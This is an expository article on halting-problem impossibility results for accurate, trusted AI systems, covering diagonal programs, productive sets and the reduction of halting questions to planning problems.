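# Can an accurate, trusted AI system answer every planning problem? Impossibility arguments from the halting problem

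## Background: programs that may never stop, planning problems, and systems that can say "don't know"

The halting problem is the question of whether a computer program, started on a particular input, ever stops. No program can answer it correctly in every case. This result dates from the beginnings of computer science, and researchers have since extended it to AI systems, including those that solve planning problems. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and the permitted moves. Solving it means finding moves that lead to the goal or showing that none do.

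If planning problems may involve an unlimited number of possible situations, an AI system that never gives a wrong answer has to output "don't know" on some of them. This follows from mathematics of the 1930s. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, computer scientists at Google Research and the University of Southern California, showed that people who trust such a system, meaning that they take its freedom from error as given, can settle in a few lines certain problems on which it has to abstain. The problems in the proofs are artificial and built around the system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan grant that it might still solve a vast number of interesting ones.

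### Programs, configurations and halting

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its input is the data it starts from. At any moment of a run, the contents of the machine's memory and its place in the code determine what happens next. Together, these are called a configuration. Turing (1936) introduced the idea in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, for an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. Its "complete configuration" consists of all the symbols on the tape, the square under the reading head and the machine's internal condition, and Turing called the changes from one complete configuration to the next "moves". A run of a program is a chain of configurations in which each one determines the next, and the program halts if the chain ends.

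It is often easy to tell whether a program will halt. A program that only counts down from ten will halt, and one whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning will not. If the same configuration occurs twice in a run, the program will repeat the same steps forever, and anyone who keeps a record of the run can detect this. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the difficulty lies entirely with programs that run forever without ever repeating a configuration.

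Suppose a program searches the positive whole numbers for a solution to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than two, and stops if it finds one. The numbers it tries keep growing, so it never returns to an earlier configuration. It halts only if Fermat's last theorem is false. Until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, nobody knew for certain whether the program would stop, and running it for a century without finding a solution would not have settled the question.

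A problem is decidable if some procedure gives the correct yes or no on every instance in finite time. The halting problem fails this standard only for programs that never halt. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. If the program never halts, the run goes on forever, and the fact that it is still running never shows that it won't stop later. Logicians call a problem semi-decidable when some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no".

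Non-halting is not even semi-decidable. If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because one can run the two procedures side by side and take the answer of whichever finishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states this basic fact of computability theory in terms of sets of numbers. Since halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, no procedure can confirm every program that runs forever. Some methods confirm many such programs, for example by spotting a repeated configuration, but every method misses some.

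### What Turing and Gödel proved

Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. He used this result to prove that no general procedure can determine whether a given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is provable. Determining provability is the Entscheidungsproblem ("decision problem") of the paper's title, which the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed.

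Strictly speaking, the same paper does not prove that the halting problem is undecidable, although textbooks usually credit it with the result. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Turing's machines are supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. The self-referential proof that students now learn appears in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. But the step from printing to halting is tiny. If a program prints a special symbol just before it stops, and at no other time, then asking whether it stops is the same as asking whether it prints that symbol. Hamkins and Nenu therefore accept the statement that Turing "essentially proved" the result, which seems fair.

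Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The first theorem, in its modern form, states that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Unprovability is always relative to one particular system. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to think, as people often do, that Gödel found truths nobody can ever prove. Adding a system's unprovable statement as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves it in one line but has an unprovable statement of its own. The results on AI are relative in the same way. Each proof constructs a problem that one particular system cannot solve but another may solve easily.

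Semi-decidability connects Gödel's and Turing's results. A computer can list all the proofs of a formal system. Suppose the system proved only true statements and, for every program, proved either that it halts or that it doesn't. Then an algorithm could decide the halting problem by listing proofs until it found one that settled the program in question. No algorithm can decide the halting problem, so a formal system that proves only true statements must leave the question unsettled for some program.

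### Planning problems

In Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a planning problem consists of states, moves, a start state, a goal state and an explicit program that computes which state each move leads to. The solver must produce a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or prove that none exists.

The sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame is a familiar planning problem. It has about 21 trillion arrangements, so a computer could in principle search them all to determine whether one arrangement can be reached from another. Some cases don't require a search. For example, a short argument about odd and even numbers of swaps proves that no sequence of moves can exchange tiles 14 and 15 and leave everything else in place.

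Panigrahy and Sharan allow the number of states to be infinite, as it is whenever a state includes a quantity with no upper limit, such as a stock of parts or a counter. If each state offers finitely many moves, an exhaustive search will still find a plan if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end. Halting and non-halting differ in the same way, because a run of a program is itself a planning problem, with the program's configurations as states.

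### The definitions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Four terms in the 2026 theorem have looser everyday meanings, so the definitions matter. Panigrahy and Sharan define an AI system as anything that takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". The system may use random choices and need not give reasons or a proof.

A very simple system of this kind will serve as an illustration. Given a program and an input, it runs the program for a million steps and keeps a record of the configurations. If the program stops, the system outputs "halts". If a configuration repeats, it outputs "does not halt". Otherwise it outputs "don't know". (The programs here are deterministic, which means that they leave nothing to chance.)

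A system is accurate if, on every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains. If the system uses randomness, every answer it gives with probability above zero must be correct. The million-step checker is accurate because it answers "stops" only when the program has stopped, and "never stops" only when the program has repeated a configuration and so must loop forever.

A system that outputs "don't know" on every instance is accurate but useless, so we would also like a system to be complete, meaning that it gives an answer other than "don't know" on every instance. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a system that always outputs "halts" is complete. The million-step checker is not complete, because it runs out of steps on the Fermat program and outputs "don't know".

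A group trusts a system if every member assumes that it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this assumption to have any basis, such as a proof, years of testing or both. But each member must make the assumption outright and be prepared to use it as a premise in an argument, so an engineer who thinks a system is accurate with 99% probability does not trust it in this sense. Programmers who read the few lines of the million-step checker and see why it cannot err would trust it.

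A system can have either accuracy or trust without the other. A company might train a neural network to judge programs, and the network might never give a wrong answer, even though no available test or theory could establish this. That system would be accurate, but nobody would have grounds to trust it. Now suppose the million-step checker had a bug and compared only part of the memory when looking for repeated configurations. It would then sometimes wrongly output "does not halt" for a program that was just counting in the part it ignored. If none of the test programs used that part, the engineers would go on trusting an inaccurate system.

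The definition of human-level reasoning is the most demanding. A system meets it if it has some probability above zero of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan explain the idea with chess: if most players could provably solve certain positions without much difficulty, and a supposedly human-level system struggled with them, the system would be missing some part of human thinking. The million-step checker fails the definition because it cannot solve the Fermat program, which Wiles's proof shows runs forever.

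Many readers will find this definition too strict for the name "human-level". Other definitions of highly capable AI ask for performance above that of people across a wide range of tasks, and tolerate an occasional lapse. Panigrahy and Sharan instead require the system to solve every instance that a human can provably solve, whether or not it outperforms anybody. A system that had proved a thousand theorems beyond the reach of any mathematician would still fail if it missed one easy problem. An individual mathematician would presumably fail too, since other people have proofs that she could not have found. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim that certain gaps exist, not as a ranking of people and machines by general ability.

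### Two claims that are easy to confuse

An accurate system cannot be complete, which follows almost immediately from the undecidability of the halting problem. A system that was both accurate and complete for halting questions would decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do. The same is true for planning problems with unlimited state spaces, because they include the halting questions. This argument depends only on whether the system's answers are true, and not on anything about people. The result is essentially Turing's.

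The incompleteness of accurate systems does not by itself show that AI cannot match human reasoning. A really good system might abstain only on problems that no human can solve either.

Panigrahy and Sharan rule this out for systems that are trusted as well as accurate. Their proof uses a program that runs the system on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the system predicts. The system has to abstain on this program, yet anyone who trusts the system, and so assumes that it is accurate, can prove in a few lines what the program will do. Their main theorem is that an accurate system trusted by some group of people is not a human-level reasoning system. They prove it for planning, for program verification (here, deciding whether a program stops on every input) and for reachability in finite graphs, a related but bounded problem. In the planning case, the system outputs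 "don't know" on a problem even though a short proof shows that no sequence of moves reaches the goal.

Equivalently, a system can have at most two of the three properties: being accurate, trusted and human-level. The million-step checker is accurate and trusted but not human-level. A system that is trusted and human-level must give a wrong answer somewhere. If a system is accurate and human-level, then nobody takes its accuracy for granted. Trust depends on the users, so, oddly, a system could meet the definition of human-level reasoning one day and fail it the next, with no change to its code, because someone had begun to trust it. Readers of the theorem will probably disagree mainly about whether this is a discovery about AI or a side effect of the definitions.

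The theorem is also narrower than an older, much-disputed argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's work that human minds can do what no machine can. A standard objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general. Their result covers only systems that are both accurate and assumed to be accurate.

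The version of the theorem that Panigrahy and Sharan posted in September 2025 called an accurate system "safe" and a human-level reasoning system "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. It therefore presented the result as the incompatibility of safety, trust and AGI. The version in the proceedings of the *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2026) uses "accurate" and "human-level reasoning" instead. These terms suit the mathematics better, because under the 2025 wording a system that gave a poisoner flawless instructions would have counted as safe.

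## A program that does the opposite of what the system predicts

Panigrahy and Sharan derive their result on planning from a short program that they call Turing_program. It takes a program P and an input I, runs the AI system on them, and acts on the output. With A standing for the system, it reads:

```
Turing_program(P, I):
    run A on (P, I)
    if A outputs "does not halt":
        stop
    otherwise:
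        loop forever
```

A can be any system that takes a program and an input and outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know", however it arrives at that output. It might be a few lines of code or a large language model, but it must itself be a program so that another program can run it.

Ordinary programs cause no difficulty. If P counts down from ten and stops, a competent A outputs "halts" and Turing_program loops forever. If P only jumps back to its first line, a competent A outputs "does not halt" and Turing_program stops. In both cases A is right about P, and Turing_program does the opposite of what P does. The difficulty arises when P is itself built from Turing_program.

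### Running the program on its own text

A program is a piece of text, and other programs can take it as input. A word counter can count the words in its own source code. Panigrahy and Sharan use this freedom in a second definition:

```
self_Turing_program(P) = Turing_program(P, P)
```

self_Turing_program takes a text and passes two copies of it to Turing_program, one as the program in question and the other as that program's input. Suppose we run self_Turing_program on its own text, S. Turing_program then runs A on the question of whether program S halts on input S. Program S on input S is the run in progress, so the run stops if A outputs "does not halt" and loops forever if A outputs "halts". A diagonal program is a program that runs a system on a question about the program itself and then does the opposite of what the system predicts.

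The definition of S is not circular. S consists of the code of A, the few lines of Turing_program and an instruction to use the input twice, all written before anyone runs S, and it does not contain a copy of itself. The self-reference comes entirely from the choice of input, as it does when someone runs the word counter on its own source code.

Some versions of the argument use a program that refers to itself by name. These are also legitimate, because Kleene proved in 1938 that it is always possible to write a program so that it has access to its own complete text. Programmers have written programs that print their own source code, for example.

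Another, more philosophical worry concerns circularity. In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing*, Hehner (2014) calls the halting problem a version of the Liar's Paradox, the puzzle about a sentence that declares itself false. The two are alike, but the diagonal program always has a definite behaviour, whereas the liar sentence cannot consistently be either true or false. A is a definite program, so it does something or other when it receives S twice, and the remaining lines of the diagonal program determine what happens next. A contradiction appears only if we also assume that A always answers and is always right. The usual conclusion, which seems correct, is that no such A exists.

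The word "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in the same order. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text, and the diagonal cells are those where a program meets its own text. If A answered all the diagonal questions correctly, self_Turing_program would differ from every program in the table in at least one cell. But self_Turing_program has a row in the table too, and it cannot differ from itself, so A cannot answer all the diagonal questions correctly.

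Turing's original diagonal argument used sequences of digits, as Hamkins and Nenu explain. He supposed that some procedure could identify every machine that prints binary digits forever. One could then list the machines' sequences and flip the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. A machine could compute the resulting sequence, yet it would be missing from a list of all such sequences. The modern version doesn't need a list, because the program supplies the diagonal entry by running on its own text.

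### The four things A can do

When A receives S as both program and input, it can output one of its three answers or fail to return at all.

| What A does | What self_Turing_program does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs "halts" | Loops forever | Wrong answer |
| Outputs "does not halt" | Stops | Wrong answer |
| Outputs "don't know" | Loops forever | No error, but no answer |
| Never returns | Never stops, because A never finishes | No error, but no answer |

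If A is accurate, it never gives a wrong answer, so only the last two rows are possible. In both, self_Turing_program runs forever on its own text, and A does not output "does not halt".

The fourth row differs slightly from Panigrahy and Sharan's description, in which the program enters its infinite loop whenever A fails to output "does not halt". If A never returns, the program never reaches the loop. It still never stops, so their conclusion stands. But their statement that the system outputs "don't know" on such an instance holds only for systems that finish, because one that doesn't finish outputs nothing.

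Making A cleverer does not help. If its developers add a rule that detects A's own diagonal program, the result must still fall into one of the four rows. The diagonal program contains A, including the new rule, so if the rule makes A output "does not halt", the program halts and the output is false. At best, the rule makes A output "don't know" quickly.

The argument depends on A being accurate. An inaccurate A might output "does not halt", and the program would then halt. Someone with no opinion about whether A is accurate therefore cannot use this proof to conclude that the program runs forever, which is why the theorem involves trust.

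### A checker that looks 1,000 steps ahead

A small example shows how a system misses its own diagonal program. Let A be the million-step checker described earlier, with its limit lowered to 1,000 steps. It is still accurate, and it looks for repetitions by comparing each new configuration with every earlier one.

When self_Turing_program runs on S, it starts A, which begins to simulate program S on input S. The simulated program first starts its own copy of A, which begins to simulate S on S in turn. Each nested simulation runs more slowly than the one around it.

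The slowdown is considerable. A has one earlier configuration to compare with the new one after simulating the first step, two after the second, and so on, so a full run of 1,000 steps takes 500,500 comparisons. Even if each comparison took only one step, the inner copy of A could simulate at most 44 steps by the time the outer A had simulated its 1,000. The copy inside that one could simulate at most eight.

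The outer A therefore reaches its limit while the simulated program is still running the inner A. It has not detected the simulated program stopping. It has not detected a repeated configuration either, because a deterministic program that repeats a configuration loops forever, and the inner A always finishes if it has enough time. So the outer A outputs "don't know", and Turing_program takes the "otherwise" branch and begins to loop.

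The program loops in the simplest way, by returning to the same configuration again and again, which is what A was built to detect. A misses the loop because it begins only after A has finished, more than half a million steps into the run, and A simulated only the first 1,000 steps. Raising the limit doesn't help, because A then takes longer to finish and the loop in its new diagonal program starts later. Simulating a number of steps always takes A at least that many steps, so the simulation can never get past the point where A finishes.

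A second checker with a much larger limit could simulate the whole run of the first and correctly output "does not halt". But the second checker would have its own diagonal program, which it would fail to classify correctly.

A could instead have no limit and simulate the program until it stops or repeats a configuration. This A is also accurate. On S, it would simulate a program that runs A, which simulates a program that runs A, and so on without end, so it would never return, as in the table's fourth row. The run would also never repeat a configuration. If it did, A would eventually find the repetition and output "does not halt", and the program would stop, but a deterministic run that repeats a configuration cannot stop.

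### The mirror version, in which the program stops

Panigrahy and Sharan's second diagonal program, Turing_program_v2, reverses the roles:

```
Turing_program_v2(P, I):
    run A on (P, I)
    if A outputs "always halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

The word "always" is needed because programs may also make random choices. For a deterministic program, "always halts" means "halts". As before, self_Turing_program_v2(P) is Turing_program_v2(P, P), and the argument depends on running this program on its own text.

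If A outputs "always halts", the program loops forever and A is wrong. If A outputs "never halts", the program stops and A is wrong. If A outputs "don't know", the program stops. So if A is accurate and returns an output, that output must be "don't know", even though the program stops. In planning terms, this gives a problem that has a solution the system cannot find, whereas the first version gives a problem with no solution.

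In the usual textbook proof, the two versions are the same. The program that Hamkins and Nenu describe loops if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no, and there is no third possibility. The same is true of the proof in "An impossible program", a letter that the computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) sent to *The Computer Journal*. Strachey assumes a function that returns True for every routine that terminates and False for every other routine. He then gives a routine of a few lines for which the function has "exactly the wrong value", and concludes that the function cannot exist.

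The textbook program has two versions when A can also output "don't know", because the programmer has to decide how the program responds to that output. Turing_program loops on "don't know", and Turing_program_v2 stops. A may also never return, in which case neither program gets past the line that runs A, so neither stops.

This is harmless for the first version, which was supposed to run forever, but it breaks the second, which was supposed to stop. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore require A to be well-behaved in the second version, meaning that A stops on every input. They note that a fixed time limit on A ensures this.

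The proof needs this requirement. A system could run the given deterministic program with no time limit and output "always halts" if the run ends. This system would be accurate and would give the right answer for every deterministic program that halts, so no proof could show that it misses one. If we build Turing_program_v2 around this system and run the program on its own text, the system runs the program, which runs the system, and so on forever. The program never halts, so the system is right not to output "always halts". No comparable system exists for the first version, because no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever.

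The second version works as intended with the 1,000-step checker, which is well-behaved. The checker outputs "don't know", and the program then stops immediately. Anyone who runs the program long enough will see it stop, without assuming anything about the checker's accuracy. For the first version, waiting would never be enough to establish what the program does without some further argument.

### Programs that stop on every input

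Both versions so far concern one program on one input. Software developers usually want to know whether a program will stop on every input it might receive. Running the program can only show that it stops on one input at a time, so this method can't check every input if there are infinitely many.

A famous example is a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the program passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it stops at 1. The Collatz problem, still unsolved in 2026, is whether the program stops for every starting number.

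Whether a program stops on every input is a question of the same logical form as the one in Turing's central proof, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. The first asks whether, for every input, there is a moment when the program has stopped, and the second asks whether, for every number n, there is a moment when the machine has printed n digits. Hamkins and Nenu note that questions of this form can be strictly harder than the halting problem. Even a program that could get the correct answer to any halting question could not decide all of them.

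Panigrahy and Sharan's program for this task is Gödel_program. A now receives a program without a particular input and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simple form, Gödel_program runs A on Gödel_program itself, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. This is the mirror version again, and it has the same weakness. If A never returns, Gödel_program never stops, so it isn't well-behaved and A hasn't failed to identify a well-behaved program. Randomness also causes trouble, because A might output "don't know" on one run and "well-behaved" on the next.

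The full form avoids both problems by never running A at all. Instead, it takes a trace as part of its input. A trace is a complete record of a finished run of A, step by step, from receiving a program to giving an output. In slightly simplified form:

```
Gödel_program(P, T):
    if T is not a valid trace of A run on P:
        stop with output 0
    if T does not end with the output "well-behaved":
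        stop with output 0
    if (P, T) is a valid input for P:
        run P on (P, T)
        output the word "Not" followed by P's output
```

Checking a trace is a finite job, like checking the record of a chess game. The checker goes through the moves one by one and confirms that the rules allow each one. It does not have to find good moves or wait for anyone to play.

The first half of the proof shows that if A is accurate, Gödel_program stops on every input. The checks on T always finish. If T is not a valid trace of A giving the output "well-behaved" for P, Gödel_program stops at once. Otherwise it runs P, the only step that could run forever. Since A is accurate, P stops on every input, including (P, T), so Gödel_program stops too.

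The second half shows that an accurate A never outputs "well-behaved" for Gödel_program. Suppose it did, and let T* be the trace of that run. Suppose Gödel_program then receives its own text and T* as input. Because the trace is valid and ends with "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs the program it received, which is itself, on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Its output would therefore have to equal "Not" followed by that same output. No finite text equals itself with an extra word in front, so Gödel_program cannot produce an output on this input.

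Panigrahy and Sharan state this second half without the condition that A is accurate, and describe the contradiction as a deterministic program having two different outputs on the same input. This is not quite right, because without that condition there is no contradiction. A system that outputs "well-behaved" for every program will also do so for Gödel_program. When Gödel_program then receives its own text and the trace, it calls itself on the same input, endlessly, and never produces an output. In that case Gödel_program is not well-behaved, and the system was wrong. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes accuracy from the start, but the second half needs that assumption too.

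The trace makes the result much more general, because A need not always halt or be deterministic. If A runs forever on some program, it never produces an output, so there is no finished trace to give Gödel_program. If A makes random choices, the trace records their outcomes, and it is valid as long as A could have taken each step. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, the trace would include the words it picked.

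Since an accurate system has no chance of giving a wrong answer, a single valid trace ending in "well-behaved" guarantees that P stops. If A had even a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting "well-behaved" for Gödel_program, a trace of that run would exist, and Gödel_program would run forever on it. An accurate A must therefore have no chance of giving this answer, however many times we ask.

### An algorithm that finds what a system misses

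For any accurate system A, the diagonal construction produces a specific program that A misses, rather than only proving that one exists. To get an instance that A misses, one copies A's code into a template a few lines long and uses the resulting text as both program and input. This can be done in a text editor without understanding how A works.

Emil Post's *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) turned this observation into a general theory. Post studied lists that a mechanical process can generate. We can turn any AI system A into such a list by running A on all instances side by side, giving each a few steps at a time, and writing down an instance whenever A outputs "does not halt". If A is accurate, every instance on the list runs forever.

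Post's own example concerns statements of the form "the number n belongs to the set that process B generates". A mechanical process can list all the true statements of this kind, but not all the false ones. Suppose a mechanical process produces a list F that contains only false ones. If we number all the processes, we can collect every n for which F contains the statement that n belongs to the set generated by process number n. A mechanical process can generate this collection too, so that process has a number, say v.

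The collection contains v only if F contains the statement that v belongs to it. But F contains only false statements, so if it contained this one, v would not belong, which is a contradiction. The statement is therefore not in F, so v does not belong, and the statement is a false one that F omits. Post stresses that the omitted statement "can actually be found" from a description of F.

If we read "belongs to the set that B generates" as "is an input on which B halts", then Post's collection consists of the programs for which A outputs that they do not halt on their own text. These are exactly the inputs on which self_Turing_program halts. The missed statement is that self_Turing_program halts on its own text. Panigrahy and Sharan's planning result therefore uses essentially the instance that Post described more than eighty years earlier. Their contribution is what they do with that instance,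 especially their use of trust.

Sets with this property are now called productive, meaning that some algorithm, given any program that lists only members of the set, produces a member that the program never lists. O'Reilly's *Theory of Computation* credits the name to J. C. E. Dekker, who wrote the paper *Productive sets* (1955). The instances of the halting problem that never halt form a productive set.

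Being productive is a stronger property than being impossible to list completely. Post also constructed sets, which he called simple, for which a mechanical process can list all the members but can correctly list only finitely many of the infinitely many non-members. An accurate system for recognising non-members of such a set would miss nearly all of them, yet no algorithm could keep producing the ones it misses. If one could, we could start with an empty list and repeatedly add the non-member it produced from the current list. That would yield an infinite list of non-members, which is impossible for a simple set. For programs that never halt, this procedure works and can go on forever, but the list never becomes complete.

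The algorithm also works on inaccurate systems. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Productive set* explains that each productive set has an algorithm that takes any mechanically generated list and finds either a member that the list omits or a non-member that it wrongly includes. The table above shows this for halting. For every system, we can write down in advance a diagonal program on which it fails in one of two ways. If the system outputs "does not halt", it is wrong, and if it does anything else, it has failed to identify a program that runs forever.

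We cannot use the algorithm to find out which of the two has happened. Post remarks that there is no general method for telling whether a given process lists only correct cases. For AI systems, this means that no general procedure can determine from the code of any AI system whether its "does not halt" answers are all correct. Anyone can construct the diagonal program, but to conclude from the proof that it runs forever, one needs some other reason to believe that the system is accurate.

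## Turning a halting question into a planning problem

The diagonal program shows that an accurate system must fail to classify some program that runs forever. To get a similar result for planning, Panigrahy and Sharan translate questions about programs into questions about plans. Their definition requires each planning problem to include a program that computes the next state, or a "not allowed" state if the move is illegal. A short description can therefore define a problem with infinitely many states, because nobody has to list them in advance.

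### From configurations to states

The translation, or reduction, starts from a program P and an input I. The states of the planning problem are the configurations of P, and each move is one step of execution. The start state is the configuration in which P has just received I, and the goal is a configuration in which P has halted. A sequence of moves from start to goal exists exactly when P halts on I.

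A very small program will do as an example. It stores one whole number, x, which may be negative:

```
1: if x = 0, stop; otherwise go to line 2
2: subtract 2 from x and go to line 1
```

A configuration of this program consists of a line number and a value of x. The first few states for two different inputs are:

| Moves made | Input 4 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | line 1, x = 4 | line 1, x = 3 |
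| 1 | line 2, x = 4 | line 2, x = 3 |
| 2 | line 1, x = 2 | line 1, x = 1 |
| 3 | line 2, x = 2 | line 2, x = 1 |
| 4 | line 1, x = 0 | line 1, x = −1 |
| 5 | stopped (the goal) | line 2, x = −1 |

With input 4, the planning problem has a solution of five moves. With input 3, x skips over zero and keeps falling, so the program never stops and never repeats a configuration. A search that follows the moves would go on forever, but there is a short proof that no plan exists. Since x starts odd and subtracting 2 keeps it odd, it can never equal zero, which is even. The argument resembles the one about tiles 14 and 15 in the sliding puzzle. An infinite state space therefore doesn't by itself make a planning problem impossible to answer, and a planner that looks for arguments of this kind could answer this one.

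The translation repackages P's code as the program that computes the next state. This doesn't require running P, so it takes only a moment even if P would run forever. The definition allows only one goal state, but a program may stop with many different contents in its memory. Adding a move that clears the memory after the program stops makes every halting run end in the same state.

We can find a problem that a given planner cannot solve by wrapping the planner in a few lines of code. The wrapped system takes a program and an input, translates them into a planning problem and runs the planner on it. It outputs "halts" if the planner returns a plan, "does not halt" if the planner establishes that there is none, and "don't know" otherwise. If the planner is accurate, so is the wrapped system. Translating the wrapped system's diagonal program gives a planning problem that the planner cannot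 solve. The goal of this problem is reachable only if the planner concludes that it is unreachable, and most of the states are snapshots of the planner's memory as it works on the same problem.

### Problems that leave nothing to choose

A deterministic program has only one possible next step, so the solver of a translated problem has only one permitted action in each state. The problem is hard only because the number of states has no limit and nobody knows in advance how far to follow them.

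Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, discusses a similar translation for a planning program called TWEAK. He notes that the proof shows that the shortest plan may be arbitrarily long, not that planning is a complicated process. Solving the translated problems takes no backtracking, meaning the planner never has to return to an earlier choice and try something else.

One could fairly object that this is prediction, not planning, because someone who asks for a delivery route wants help choosing between roads and doesn't care whether some computer program stops. But *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) describes classical planning as the problem of reaching a goal in a possibly infinite space of states, and the name "planning" as a reference to the application. The translated problems count as planning under that description.

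Narrowing the definition to exclude problems with a single move per state would not help much. We could add a lamp to the problem and, in every state, a second move that switches the lamp on or off. Every state would then have a choice of moves, and the new problem would have a plan exactly when the old one did.

In other undecidable problems, the choices do matter. One is Post's correspondence problem, a tile puzzle from 1946. Each tile has one string of symbols on its upper half and another on its lower half, and the player may use any number of copies of each tile. The aim is to lay a row of tiles in which the upper halves and the lower halves spell the same string.

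Suppose there are three kinds of tile: 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11. If the player lays the first kind, then the third, the second and the third again, both halves spell 101110011. A player who begins with 10 over 00 has already lost, because the first symbols differ and no later tile can change them. In the planning problem, each state is the row of tiles laid so far, and the player has three possible moves from each state.

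No program can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a matching row exists. One can design the tiles so that any matching row must spell out a run of a given program, from its start until it stops. A halting question can therefore be turned into a puzzle with many real choices. It seems fair to call such puzzles planning problems, though they are not typical ones.

### Finding a plan and ruling one out

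Breadth-first search looks at every state that is one move from the start, then every state that is two moves away, and so on. If each state has at most b moves, there are at most bⁿ sequences of n moves, so each round finishes and the search eventually finds a plan if one exists. A search that followed one path to its end before trying another could get stuck on an endless path and never find a three-move plan elsewhere.

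Plan existence is therefore semi-decidable when each state has finitely many moves. This remains true with infinitely many moves if we can number them, because in round n the search can try all sequences of up to n moves that use only the first n moves in each state.

Planning questions of this general kind can also be translated into halting questions. A program that runs a breadth-first search and stops only when it reaches the goal will halt exactly when a plan exists. Since each problem can be translated into the other, neither is harder than the other.

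TWEAK uses breadth-first search, and Chapman proved that it finds a correct plan whenever there is one. If there is none, it either reports that or never finishes. Chapman gives an example in which it never finishes. Two facts, g and h, are both false at the start and should both be true at the end. One action makes g true but requires h to be false, and the other makes h true but requires g to be false. Whichever action comes first blocks the other, so there is no plan.

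This problem has only three reachable states, so a search that recorded the states it had visited would finish almost at once. But TWEAK searches through plans rather than states, so it builds longer and longer chains in which the two actions alternate. A planner can therefore also run forever because of how it searches, even when the problem is tiny.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a practical consequence for systems that combine switches with continuous quantities such as temperature. If a planner finds no plan for such a system, its users can't conclude that none exists.

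Showing that no plan exists takes a different kind of evidence, such as the argument about odd numbers. That argument uses an invariant, a property that the start state has, every move preserves and the goal lacks. Every problem without a plan has an invariant, reachability from the start, but checking that the goal lacks this property means answering the original question. An invariant is useful only if we can check it, and no checking method can cover every problem without a plan, because non-halting would then be semi-decidable.

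This asymmetry explains why only the mirror version of the diagonal program, which produces a problem that has a plan, needs a planner that always stops. An accurate planner with no time limit can find every plan that exists, so the only problems it must fail to answer are ones with no plan.

In the mirror version, the plan that the planner misses follows the planner's own run, with one move for each step the planner takes and a few more for the program to process the output and stop. A planner that gives up after a million steps therefore misses a plan of slightly more than a million moves. Finding this plan takes many steps but no choices, since each state allows only one move.

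### Planning languages with facts and operators

Users of most planners describe problems in a planning language, not with an arbitrary program for computing the next state. The theorem applies only if that language can express the translated problems. If it can, we can build the diagonal program for any accurate planner that uses the language and translate that program into a planning problem in the language.

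Many planning languages descend from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. A state is a set of facts, such as "block a is on block b". An action, or operator, has preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand), an add list (facts it makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false). To pick up block a from block b, the robot's hand must be empty and nothing may be on top of a. The add list then contains the facts that the hand holds a and that nothing is on top of b, and the delete list contains the facts that a is on b and that the hand is empty.

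Chapman built TWEAK to give planners of this kind a rigorous basis. The first of his report's two undecidability theorems is that any Turing machine and its input can be written as a planning problem for TWEAK. One fact gives the machine's internal state, another gives the position of its reading head, and others give the contents of each tape square and which squares are neighbours. Each rule of the machine becomes an operator. A plan is then a record of the machine's run, and one exists exactly when the machine halts.

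Chapman admitted that the theorem was "weaker than it may appear". The tape is unlimited, so the start state needs infinitely many facts to describe its squares. Chapman left open whether planning becomes decidable when the start state is finite.

The second theorem uses a finite start state but changes the language to allow "actions whose effects are a function of their input situation". Its proof encodes a machine with two counters, which can add one to either counter, subtract one or test whether it is zero. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can.

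Some researchers took the quoted phrase to refer to conditional effects, as when pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. *When is Planning Decidable?*, by Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian of the University of Maryland, showed that this reading was wrong. The two counters have no upper bound, so the language needs infinitely many names for numbers, and the undecidability comes from those names. Conditional effects don't contribute to it, because several ordinary operators can replace a conditional one. For the switch, one operator applies when the lamp is off and another when it is on.

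A language can have infinitely many names in two ways. It can have infinitely many constants, which are basic names such as a, b and c, or it can have a function symbol, which makes new names out of old ones. For example, the constant 0 and the function symbol "next" give us next(0), next(next(0)) and so on. Logicians call names without variables ground terms.

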